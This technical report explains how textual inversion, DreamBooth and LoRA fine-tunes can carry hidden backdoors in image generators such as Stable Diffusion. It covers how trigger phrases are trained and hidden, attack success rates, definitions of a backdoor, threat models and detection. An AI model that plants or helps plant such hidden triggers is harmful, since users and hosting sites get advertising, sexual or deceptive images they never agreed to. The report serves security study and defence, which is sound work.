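# Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA fine-tunes as carriers of backdoors in image generators

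## How image generators are personalised and what a backdoor is

A text-to-image generator produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known generator whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and alter. It can draw a dog, but not one particular family's dog, because no word in its training captions stood for that animal. Personalisation lets a user teach the trained generator a new subject or style from a handful of images, together with a word or phrase that calls it up. This report covers three personalisation methods, textual inversion, DreamBooth and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). People share the resulting files in large numbers on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face.

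A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a model so that it appears only under a condition the user does not know about. In an image generator, the condition is usually a phrase in the prompt, and the behaviour is a picture of something the user never asked for. Personalisation ties phrases to pictures, so it can also tie a phrase to the wrong picture. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues were the first to show this, in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). How well it works depends a good deal on which part of the generator the personalisation method changes.

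### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

In version 1.5 of the model, a tokeniser cuts a prompt such as "a dog on a beach" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The settings file on Hugging Face lists a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and a limit of 77 per prompt. A common word such as "dog" is a single token, but the tokeniser usually splits an invented name into several.

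A lookup table then converts each index into its own row of 768 numbers, called the token embedding. At this stage, "dog" has the same embedding in every prompt. The text encoder then mixes the rows so that each position reflects the words before it as well as its own. The encoder is part of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's developers used the pretrained encoder without training it further, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*. The encoder outputs 77 rows of 768 numbers, and the rest of the system receives nothing else from the prompt.

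The picture starts as random noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than directly on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, in which an autoencoder compresses each image to a much smaller array. In the settings published on Hugging Face, the latent has 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. A large network, the denoiser, takes the noisy latent and estimates which part of it is noise. The sampling program removes some of that estimate and runs the denoiser again, typically for a few dozen rounds. When the latent is clean, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands it into the finished picture. The denoiser makes up most of the model, with 859,520,964 parameters listed in Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet*.

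Text enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each of these computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c.$$

Here $c$ is the text encoder's output, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's current internal representation of the noisy latent, $d$ is the length of a query vector, and the three $W$ matrices are learned weights. Each location in the image forms a query, compares it with one key per token, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and combines the tokens' values in those proportions. The locations where the dog is taking shape draw mostly on the values for "dog". Two phrases with nearly the same keys and values will therefore produce nearly the same picture, even if their wording differs.

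During generation the denoiser usually runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $s \ge 1$ is the guidance scale. A larger $s$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

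Training uses a single measure of error, the noise-prediction loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The training program picks an image with its caption $y$ and compresses the image to a latent $z$. It draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a time step $t$ between 1 and a maximum $T$, then mixes the noise into the latent to get $z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes $z_t$, $t$ and the encoded caption $c$ and predicts the noise. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all these random choices.

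This formula does not measure whether a caption is true. If every picture captioned "dog" shows a cat, the model lowers its loss by learning to draw cats for "dog". Ordinary training therefore depends on accurate captions, and an attacker can create a backdoor with only a few well-chosen, deliberately false ones.

### What each personalisation method changes

Textual inversion changes the least. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, add one made-up word to the vocabulary and look for the embedding that makes the existing model draw the new subject. They use three to five images, pair them with neutral captions of the form "a photo of" followed by the made-up word, and solve

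$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y))\big\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

which is the ordinary training loss with the text encoder and the denoiser both frozen. Only the vector $v$ moves. It starts from the embedding of a rough description, "cat" for a cat, and drifts to wherever the reconstruction is best. Gal and colleagues worked on an earlier latent diffusion model with a different text encoder; in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the same procedure learns 768 numbers, about one for every 1.1 million in the denoiser. Stored at the usual precision, they take up three kilobytes.

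The new word then works much like any other. A longer prompt can use it to have the frozen model put the subject on a beach or render it as an oil painting. Prompts without the new word produce exactly the same images as before, because none of the parameters they use have changed. However, a single vector can only represent something the frozen denoiser can already draw.

DreamBooth removes that limit by retraining the model. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, also start from three to five images, but they caption each with a rare identifier followed by a class noun, such as "a [V] dog". In the common Stable Diffusion version, the text encoder stays fixed and training can change all 860 million of the denoiser's weights. The identifier is made of existing tokens. Ruiz and colleagues looked for rare ones because a familiar word such as "special" already has a meaning, which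 training would have to undo before attaching a new one. The class noun lets the model reuse what it already knows about dogs in general, such as how they sit and how they look from behind.

Retraining on five photographs has an obvious danger, which is that every dog turns into this dog. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, and they counter it with a second term in the loss. Before training begins, the original model generates a batch of ordinary dogs. Training then minimises

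$$L_{\text{subject}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{class}},$$

where $L_{\text{subject}}$ is the denoising error on the user's photographs under the identifier caption, $L_{\text{class}}$ is the denoising error on the generated dogs under the plain caption "a dog", and $\lambda$ sets the balance. It is a simple trick, and attackers have a use for it too, since it keeps a change confined to one phrase.

DreamBooth's extra freedom gives a closer likeness. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people to compare the two methods on Stable Diffusion, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth for fidelity to the subject and 22% favoured textual inversion. For fidelity to the prompt, 81% favoured DreamBooth and 12% favoured textual inversion. But DreamBooth produces new weights for the whole denoiser, so sharing the result means sharing a checkpoint of several gigabytes.

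LoRA deals with the size. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and image makers later took it over. The method leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains a correction beside it:

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

The vector $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the user chooses. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Hu and colleagues multiply the correction by a constant divided by $r$, which saves them from retuning when they change the rank.

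The widest layers of Stable Diffusion's denoiser contain 1280 by 1280 matrices, each with 1,638,400 weights. A rank-8 LoRA update to one of these matrices stores 1280 × 8 = 10,240 numbers in $B$ and 8 × 1280 = 10,240 in $A$, for a total of 20,480, or 1.25% of the matrix's size. The product $BA$ is still a 1280 by 1280 matrix and can change every weight, but it uses only eight weighted sums of the input and can shift the output in only eight independent directions.

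The proportion is similar over a whole model. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, count about 11 million parameters in an ordinary LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 860 million in the denoiser. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, give 2 to 200 megabytes as the typical size of a LoRA file. Users load a LoRA on top of a base model and set its strength, usually between 0 (no effect) and 1. They can load several at once, or add $BA$ permanently to $W_0$ and save the sum. Makers of LoRAs often adapt the text encoder as well as the denoiser, so a LoRA can change both how the model encodes a prompt and how it generates the image.

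DreamBooth is a recipe for captions and loss, while LoRA is a way of storing a change to weights. The two can be combined, and many people train a LoRA with DreamBooth's recipe. For backdoors, the useful distinction is where the change is stored and whether it is distributed as a vector, a small adapter or an entire model.

### Trigger, target and the usual measurements

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger and a target. The trigger is the undisclosed condition that activates the backdoor, usually a word or phrase, and the target is the image content that the trigger should produce. According to *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the altered model, given some context plus the trigger, should draw what the clean model would draw given the same context plus the target. Without the trigger, the altered model should behave like the clean one.

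A LoRA on Civitai normally comes with a documented word that calls up its subject or style. The site's users call this a "trigger word", but "activation word" is a safer name because it avoids confusion with a backdoor's trigger. The LoRA's maker publishes the word and wants people to type it. The kind of backdoor discussed here is stored in the model's weights and is different from malicious program code inside a model file. It runs no commands on anyone's computer, and the numbers that make it up look like any others.

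An attacker can usually only make an image classifier return a wrong label from a fixed list, but can alter a generator's output in more ways. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on diffusion models, includes attacks that replace an object, change the style of the whole picture or insert a fixed patch. This variety makes success harder to score, and researchers have settled on a few measures.

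Attack success rate is the share of images generated with the trigger that show the target. Wang and colleagues measured it by generating 1,000 images from a prompt containing their trigger and using an image classifier to count how many showed the target, a zebra. The false activation rate, which Chen and colleagues call the error trigger rate, is the share of images generated without the trigger that show the target. The two rates should be reported together, but many papers report only the attack success rate.

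The other measures concern damage to the generator's ordinary output. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, commonly real photographs and images generated from thousands of ordinary captions. It passes both sets through a recognition network and compares the statistics of the network's outputs. A lower score means the sets are more alike. FID depends heavily on the set-up, so only differences between scores within one study are informative. Because it averages over thousands of captions, a backdoor that ruined only pictures of cars could barely change the score.

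CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, using the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings. A drop on ordinary prompts suggests that the model has become worse at following them. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. Researchers use it to compare the images that the clean and altered models produce from the same prompt and starting noise. A score of zero would mean that the backdoor had not changed the image.

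### Older and newer routes to the same end

Backdoor attacks on Stable Diffusion existed before anyone tried to carry them out through personalisation. One early method, Rickrolling the Artist, retrained the text encoder so that a prompt containing a trigger was encoded as a different prompt. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) instead attacked the denoiser with BadT2I, a method they introduced in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*.

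Their object attack was designed to make a "dog" prompt produce a cat when it contained the trigger. They collected 250 captioned pictures of dogs and 250 of cats. In the cat captions, they replaced "cat" with "dog" and added the trigger. They then trained the denoiser to give, for each altered caption, the same noise estimate that an untouched copy of the model gave for the original caption. A second loss term, computed on the dog pictures with their true captions, preserved the model's ordinary behaviour. This term closely resembles the class term in DreamBooth.

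With the trigger present, the attack replaced a dog with a cat in 65.8% of images and a motorbike with a bicycle in 73%. Style changes succeeded in 60.1% to 75.7% of images. Adding a fixed patch in the corner of the picture was easier, succeeding in 88.5% to 98.8%. FID hardly changed, from 12.97 for the clean model to between 12.75 and 13.44 after the attack. A triggered prompt about a puppy also produced a kitten, although the training captions never contained "puppy", so the attack had changed something about the meaning of the prompt rather than just swapping one word for another.

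When Zhai and colleagues built a trigger from everyday words, parts of the phrase activated the backdoor on their own, and preventing this took extra training examples. Such false activation recurs with nearly every later method. A second weakness is that the target is a category, so BadT2I produces an arbitrary cat rather than a particular one. Huang and colleagues argue that this limits the harm, since a picture of "a person" is far less damaging than a picture of one recognisable politician.

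Personalisation supplies exactly the missing part, because binding a phrase to one specific thing is what it is for. It is also cheap. Wang and colleagues ran the attacks side by side on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a clean model whose FID was 16.16:

| Attack | Time to plant | Samples needed | Parameters in the altered part | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 64 seconds | 635,561 (text only) | 123 million | 17.11 |
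| BadT2I | 43,962 seconds | 500 | 860 million | 16.52 |
| Personalisation (DreamBooth type) | 144 seconds | 6 | 860 million | 21.06 |
| EvilEdit | 1 second | 0 | 19 million | 16.29 |

The figure of twelve hours on a single graphics processor is harsh on BadT2I, since Zhai and colleagues report under two hours for their lightest attack, the patch attack, though on four processors. The personalised attack is still much faster, at two and a half minutes, and it uses six pictures rather than BadT2I's 500 captioned ones. But this shortcut left the personalised model visibly worse at ordinary prompts than any of the others, as the last column shows. Its LPIPS was 0.51, against 0.22 for BadT2I.

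EvilEdit, which Wang and colleagues published a year after Huang and colleagues' study, involves no training in its basic form. It rewrites the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers so that the trigger's encoding produces nearly the same keys and values as the target's encoding did under the old matrices. A penalty keeps the new matrices close to the old ones, and the resulting problem has an exact solution that takes about a second to compute. Further terms protect the individual words of a trigger phrase, because otherwise either word of a two-word trigger could produce the target on its own. In Wang and colleagues' test, every image made with the trigger showed the target.

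In Wang and colleagues' comparison, both EvilEdit and the older Rickrolling the Artist planted a backdoor faster than personalisation did. Speed varies a great deal with the method, and *STEDiff*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, still lists time and memory among the obstacles for attacks that rely on fine-tuning. Personalisation's lasting advantage is probably that it allows targets that exist only as images, whereas basic EvilEdit needs a target that can be put into words. For an image-only target, Wang and colleagues first run textual inversion to find an encoding, which adds 301 seconds, and then edit the matrices as before.

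BadT2I and EvilEdit both produce an altered base model, so the attacker has to persuade people to download that whole model in place of the one they know. Lyu and colleagues regard this as the main practical limit on the earlier attacks. With a LoRA, the victim can keep a clean base model from a trusted source and only has to add one small file to it.

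## When a personalised concept counts as a backdoor

Every personalised model is trained to respond to a special word. A LoRA of someone's dog draws that dog when the prompt contains the activation word and otherwise behaves much like the base model. That description would also fit a backdoor. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as one that makes a model perform a behaviour chosen by an adversary whenever an input follows a particular pattern. This definition would also be a fair account of how DreamBooth learns a family pet if "adversary" were replaced with "owner".

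Huang and colleagues showed that personalising a model and backdooring it differ little in practice. They kept the usual caption, "[V] dog", and training procedure but replaced the dog pictures with pictures of a pink backpack, and the model learned to draw the backpack. Because the training program does the same thing in both cases, a definition of a backdoor has to rest on something outside the program, such as what the words normally mean, what the maker told people or how the pictures affect them.

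Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to label it "cat". But a tennis ball works in much the same way on a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature the model has learned.

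### Mismatch, concealment and harm

Some backdoors, such as the one Huang and colleagues built, produce an obvious mismatch between prompt and image, which an observer can spot without knowing anyone's motives. Others produce images that still match the prompt. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that prompts about a president writing tend to produce a bald president in a red tie. The image still shows a president writing because the attack changes only details that the prompt left open. In a test on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor to version 1.5, the share of images with the chosen details rose from 12.0% in the clean model to 64.6% after the attack.

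A mismatch between prompt and image can also be trained in without any intent to attack. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) uses DreamBooth's "[V]" to call up a fixed picture that the model's owner chose in advance, which helps the owner later prove that a copy of the model came from them. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which reviews such ownership checks, describes private triggers that reuse a familiar concept and return a deliberately mismatched image. An attacker would train a model in much the same way, but the hidden response here need not harm anyone.

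An image can also only mismatch a word that already has a meaning. A picture of a backpack contradicts the word "dog", but an invented word such as "[V]" has no prior meaning and on its own could stand for anything. Its output can only be judged against what the maker told people the word would do.

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, base their definition for ordinary software and hardware on this comparison with expectations. They describe a system as states with transitions between them, and distinguish the developer's version of the system, the actual one and the one the user expects. They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that exists, at least in part, in the developer's version and the actual one but not in the user's, and that compromises the security the user expected. For a LoRA, the user's version comes from the description, preview images and activation words on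 its download page. If the page states that "[V] dog" produces a backpack, that behaviour is unusual but is not a backdoor.

Concealment alone is too broad a test for a backdoor, since no maker documents everything a LoRA has learned. Many concepts probably go undocumented only through carelessness. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) distinguish the search for backdoors from earlier work on finding the activation words and hidden concepts that a LoRA has learned.

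Fewer personalised concepts count as backdoors if the definition requires harm without consent. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposes a test for conventional computer systems, under which a mechanism must subvert its disclosed purpose, run without the owner's consent and be under the control of an undisclosed actor. The test ties consent to disclosure because owners can only agree to purposes they know about. The control requirement fits personalised models badly. An attacker who publishes a LoRA has no control over the copy on a victim's computer, and Zdziarski excludes destructive software that its creator cannot control. Machine-learning researchers use "backdoor" more broadly, for responses that the attacker fixed before release as well as those the attacker can trigger later.

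Under a workable definition, a personalised model contains a backdoor if someone deliberately gave it a response to a particular condition and hid that response from people who load or host the model, and if the response harms someone who did not agree to it. A mismatch between prompt and picture is still useful evidence, because it is what users are most likely to notice.

### Five hard cases

A LoRA for a watercolour style might also reproduce its maker's face in response to a second activation word, while its download page mentions only the style. If the maker forgot to list the word, this is poor documentation with trivial consequences. The LoRA has a backdoor if the second word instead produces sexual images and the maker left it out so that a site would accept the file, although inspecting the weights cannot show why the word was omitted.

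A style LoRA that adds a brand's logo whenever a prompt mentions sport is harder to judge. Athletes do wear logos, so the picture still fits the prompt. Any one image does only slight harm, in that the user has made an unpaid advertisement without agreeing to it. The LoRA is still a backdoor if its maker added this behaviour on purpose and hid it. If the maker disclosed the logo on the download page, the same file would only be sponsored. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could dismiss the logo as a random artefact of generation. Thomas and Francillon call this kind of construct a deniable backdoor, one that looks like a bug and that technical analysis alone cannot distinguish from an accident.

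The excuse is plausible because such accidents happen. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of one toy in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy appeared in all the images they generated from plain prompts, including one for a campfire scene. A hobbyist who trains a LoRA on photographs of a sponsored team could produce the logo adapter without meaning to. This would be a bias rather than a backdoor because nobody intended it, though the user would get the same pictures.

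A measured bias may have more than one source. Naseh and colleagues found that, for prompts combining "Chinese" and "eating", clean SDXL already drew an old person in 43.9% of images, and their attack raised this to 68.8%. Someone who tested only the altered model could easily have blamed the attacker for the entire bias.

Some adapters might have a prohibited function that only people who buy a secret key can use. Such a function counts as a backdoor even though the buyers know what their prompts will produce. The maker still hides it from the hosting site and from everyone else who downloads the file, and the buyers cannot consent for them.

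An openly advertised deepfake adapter, which produces realistic fake images of a real person without their consent, is not a backdoor. Its download page names the person and gives the activation word, so users get what they expect. It may still do more damage than any of the other cases, and the person depicted may suffer badly. A moderator can identify the adapter by reading its page, without having to look for undisclosed behaviour as they would with a backdoor.

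### Who sets off the backdoor and who is harmed

Some backdoors rely on an ordinary user typing the trigger unknowingly. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) argues that such a trigger must consist of words people already use. In that study, the altered models push pictures of burgers, coffee and drinks towards McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. Lyu and colleagues use a common adjective as the trigger, placed beside the LoRA's documented activation word. Chen and colleagues attach their target to a general concept, which they call concept hijacking.

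In these victim-triggered cases, the user is harmed first. Depending on the target, they may get advertising, propaganda or a sexual image instead of what they wanted. Chen and colleagues also consider phishing links drawn into the picture, which could cost the user money. People who later see the image may be misled too, and if it shows a real person, that person is harmed even if they never used the generator.

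Other hidden functions run only when the attacker or a customer types a secret key. Chen and colleagues call their version task injection, and they suggest that an attacker could sell the key to people who want prohibited images. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a theoretical study, distinguishes backdoors from natural flaws, which potentially anyone can exploit, because only the malicious trainer and associates know a backdoor's key. Most people who download a LoRA with a key-triggered function will never see anything wrong. The harm falls mainly on the site or generation service, which unknowingly distributes or produces prohibited content and may face legal liability, and on any real people shown in the images.

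A victim-triggered backdoor needs common words as its trigger, while an attacker-triggered one needs something that nobody will type by chance. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* reports that when the trigger was ordinary text, complete sentences containing it also began to reproduce the watermark image, and it therefore recommends a rare identifier. A model's owner can follow that advice, but an attacker who wants to reach unsuspecting users cannot. Attack success rate covers only prompts that already contain the trigger, so a high rate is little indication of how many users a victim-triggered backdoor would reach.

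*LoRango* (2026) describes a backdoor with no trigger phrase, made of two LoRAs that each work as advertised when loaded alone but redirect the picture when loaded together. The attack succeeded in 98.7% of cases on SDXL and 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% for the altered LoRAs on their own. A user might set it off by combining two styles they like, and an attacker could load the same pair deliberately, so the same backdoor can belong to either kind depending on who uses it.

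### Who trains, publishes and downloads

A threat model sets out what each party can do and see. In their threat model, Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all of the training and publishes the result on an open platform, but has no access to the victim's prompts. For LoRAs, Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot predict which base model a user will choose or which other adapters they will add, and does not know how the site's detection system works.

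| Party | Role | Can inspect | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Trains and publishes the fine-tune | Training images, captions and weights | Victims' prompts and their choice of other models |
| Sharing site | Hosts the file and its page | Description, preview images and weights | Training images and the trigger |
| User with a local copy | Downloads and runs the file | Download page, weights and generated images | Training images and the trigger |
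| User of an online generator | Sends prompts to a service | Returned images | Weights and the full prompt that reaches the model |

People with access to the weights may not examine them. Chen and colleagues observe that sites concentrate on text and images and lack tools for finding malicious functions in weights, while users typically choose LoRAs by their previews, descriptions and ratings. Liu and Zhang assume a better-equipped defender, who has the LoRA, the base model, the tokeniser and a collection of harmless LoRAs for comparison, but does not know the trigger, the target or the type of attack. Their program puts every token in the vocabulary through the adapted layers and measures how strongly the LoRA changes the response. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 this takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds, excluding loading and set-up, and does not require generating images. The program produces a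 list of suspicious tokens, but the defender still has to find out whether each one belongs to a trigger or to a harmless activation word that the maker never documented.

Users of an online generator have much less information. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that adds special words to each user's description before passing it to the model. Each special word has its own new token and learned embedding. Subscribers get a sharp image carrying a hidden 48-bit message that identifies them. For trial users, the service adds only one special word, and the image is blurred. Without any of these words, the image is black. Watermarking and paid access are legitimate purposes, but a dishonest provider could use the same method to control images through words that the user never sees.

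An attacker can also plant images in someone else's training set rather than publish a fine-tune. Jang and colleagues did this by blending logos into pictures in a shared dataset without changing the captions. Models trained on the dataset reproduced the logos with no trigger, so this was data poisoning but not a backdoor in the sense of a response to a particular condition. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), Lu, Yang and colleagues altered photographs of a water bottle so that the autoencoder compressed them to nearly the same latents as pictures containing a hidden symbol. Textual inversion learns from the latents, so it learned the symbol even though the photographs still looked like water bottles.

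An attacker who plants images in training data usually cannot choose the training method or check the finished model. Naseh and colleagues list several possible attackers, from an employee with access to the training data to an outsider who puts pictures online for a web crawler to collect. A victim who trains on planted images can examine them, whereas one who downloads a finished LoRA has only the weights.

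The trainer may then publish the result in good faith. Thomas and Francillon describe a similar problem with hardware, in which manufacturers unknowingly ship devices with backdoored third-party software. If planted images create a backdoor in a LoRA, whoever planted them intended the backdoor, and the publisher is one of the people deceived.

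## Textual inversion backdoors

Textual inversion adds one word to the generator's vocabulary and leaves all existing weights unchanged. This gives an attacker little to change, yet Huang and colleagues rate it a much better backdoor carrier than DreamBooth, the other method they tested. They call a backdoor planted this way a "nouveau-token" (new-token) attack.

### From mismatched pictures to a new word

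The attacker needs a phrase and a few pictures that do not match it. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the phrase was "[V] car" and the pictures showed a particular dog.

The attacker first adds the phrase to the vocabulary as a new entry. The tokeniser then maps the whole phrase to one new index instead of splitting it into existing tokens, and the embedding table gains a row for that index. The training program puts the phrase into neutral captions such as "a photo of a [V] car", pairs them with the dog pictures and runs ordinary textual inversion. This backpropagates the error through the frozen denoiser and text encoder but changes only the new row. The resulting vector makes the unmodified denoiser draw the dog.

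Huang and colleagues describe this as finding the target among the things the denoiser can already generate and tying it to the phrase. As with any textual inversion, the target has to be close to something the base model has learned. *Textual Inversion*, a wiki page for the AUTOMATIC1111 web interface to Stable Diffusion, gives the example of a model trained only on apples. If someone trains the word "banana" on about 20 pictures of bananas, the model can at best produce long, yellow apples. This limit is no obstacle to an attacker whose target is a dog or a famous politician, but it probably is for an exact logo.

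### Why other prompts stay the same

Textual inversion changes only the embedding of the new index, so a prompt that does not contain that index gives the same image as before. Any false activation on such a prompt would be an image that the clean model would also have produced. A method that retrains the denoiser has no comparable guarantee.

The guarantee covers token indices, not meanings. If the attacker has registered "beautiful car", a prompt for "a beautiful red car" does not activate the backdoor, because it contains both words but not the phrase, so the tokeniser uses the old entries. This precision keeps the backdoor hidden, but a small change of wording is enough to avoid triggering it.

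### Three kinds of trigger phrase

Huang and colleagues compared phrases by looking at sample images for each, all from prompts that placed an object on a road.

The simplest trigger was "[V]" alone, trained on pictures of a particular drinks can. Both "[V]" and "[V] can" produced that can, while plain "can" and "car" produced ordinary cans and cars. But "[V] car" produced cars with a surface like the can's. The vector evidently worked much like an adjective, applying the can's appearance to other nouns. A user who tried "[V]" in a few combinations might become suspicious.

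Registering the phrase "[V] dog" as one entry removed this leak. The full phrase produced the target can, and "dog" and "can" were unaffected. "[V] can" did not produce the target because "[V]" by itself was no longer an entry.

Their third phrase, "beautiful car", uses only ordinary words. It produced the target dog, while "beautiful", "car" and "dog" kept their usual meanings when used separately. Huang and colleagues consider this phrase the stealthiest because nothing in the prompt looks unusual. It is also the only one of the three that an unsuspecting person might type. However, their evidence for it is a few sample images. They report success rates only for phrases containing "[V]", which a victim would have no reason to use.

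### Success rates and ordinary output

For the numerical tests, Huang and colleagues used two phrases ("[V] car" and "[V] fridge") and five targets (a backpack, a can, a clock, a bowl of berries and a dog). They represented each target with four to six pictures of one object. For each of the ten combinations, they generated 100 images from the prompt "a photo of a" plus the phrase, then used CLIP to determine whether each image was closer to the class named in the phrase or to the target's class. The attack success rate was 0.99 for three combinations and 1.00 for the other seven.

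These rates are very high, but the test was easy. CLIP had only two classes to choose between, so any backpack would have counted as a success, not just the attacker's. Yet Huang and colleagues claim that their attack's advantage over earlier ones is that it can produce one particular object. Their sample images show the right object, but they did not measure how often that happens. They also used the shortest possible prompt, while real prompts often run to dozens of words.

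Huang and colleagues compare their overall success rate of 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I. The 69.4% is exactly the average of Zhai and colleagues' two results for replacing objects, so it probably comes from Zhai's paper and not from a new run. If so, the two rates were measured on different targets and prompts, and the 30-point gap is weak evidence that one method is better.

To check ordinary output, Huang and colleagues generated 100 images for each of seven plain words, once with the clean model and once with each of the ten backdoored ones. CLIP recognised the right object in 94% to 100% of the clean model's images and in an average of 99% or more of the backdoored models' images. They also calculated each set's FID against reference images from the clean model. To see how much FID varies by chance, they included a set from the clean model itself, made with different starting noise. For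 cars, the FID was 17.95 for the clean model and averaged 17.17 for the backdoored ones. For bowls, it was 7.22 and 7.60. The backdoored average was lower than the clean model's FID for four of the seven words and higher for three.

One would expect this scatter from random noise, because the "backdoored" model is identical to the clean model on these prompts. The test mainly confirms that the software adds the new word without changing anything else.

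### How few pictures are enough

Huang and colleagues also diluted the training set by replacing some of its six pictures of the target dog with images from the clean model that matched the phrase, such as ordinary cars for "[V] car".

| Dog pictures out of six | Success with "[V] car" | Success with "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% |
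| 6 | 100% | 100% |

With one dog among five cars, most of the training error comes from the cars, so the vector ends up representing a car. The sharp rise between two and three pictures is more surprising. The table gives only one result for each mixture, and the small dip from 75% to 73% suggests that repeating the training would change the exact numbers.

Huang and colleagues call their attack "few-shot" and write that even one picture may be enough, but they report no success rate for a set that contains only one picture. The diluted sets do not test this claim, because one dog picture among five cars is very different from one dog picture alone. They do show that four to six pictures are enough for an attacker who controls the entire set. Someone who can only slip a picture or two into another person's training folder would achieve almost nothing with this method. They would have to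 replace at least half of the folder, and the owner of six car photographs would surely notice that three of them now showed dogs.

### Getting the victim to load the word

A new vocabulary entry can affect only people who have loaded it. This is the most practical objection to the attack, and how serious it is depends on the software.

ComfyUI, an interface in which users connect processing steps into a diagram, is the safest in this respect. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Textual Inversion Embeddings Examples*, users call an embedding by typing "embedding:" followed by the file's name in the prompt. An ordinary phrase lacks this prefix, so it cannot set off a new-token backdoor.

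AUTOMATIC1111 has no such prefix. Users put the file in a folder and type its name in the prompt as ordinary text, as in the wiki's example "portrait of usada pekora", where the last two words are a character's name. The program tokenises the prompt and, at each position, checks whether the next tokens match the name of a loaded embedding. If they do, it substitutes the stored vectors. The check works the same way for invented names and everyday words, so an embedding named after a common phrase would replace that phrase in users' prompts.

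The user can at least see the trigger, because in AUTOMATIC1111 it is the name of the embedding file they put in the folder. Stable Diffusion Art's *How to use embeddings in Stable Diffusion* shows that the program also lists every loaded embedding in its start-up messages, and it can record the names of the embeddings used with each image. An odd name would probably stand out among three embeddings, but a user with two hundred may never read the list. The guide also advises users to rename a downloaded file to a keyword that the model does not already have. Anyone who does this removes the attacker's phrase without knowing it was there.

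Programmers often run image generators with Diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face. They load the base model first and then add the embedding with a separate command, as Hugging Face's *Textual Inversion* guide describes. Most new words in the examples are in angle brackets, which makes them hard to confuse with normal text, but this is only a convention. An embedding's public name can also differ from the text that activates it. For example, Hugging Face's reference page for the loading command, also titled *Textual Inversion*, includes a repository called "moeb-style" whose word is "<moe-bius>". A user who reads only the repository's name may not know exactly which text the new entry will match. The loading command also lets users replace the supplied word with their own, and another command removes an embedding.

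An attacker can thus hijack an ordinary phrase in AUTOMATIC1111, and probably in Diffusers, but only if the victim downloads a file that exists only to add a word and then overlooks that word.

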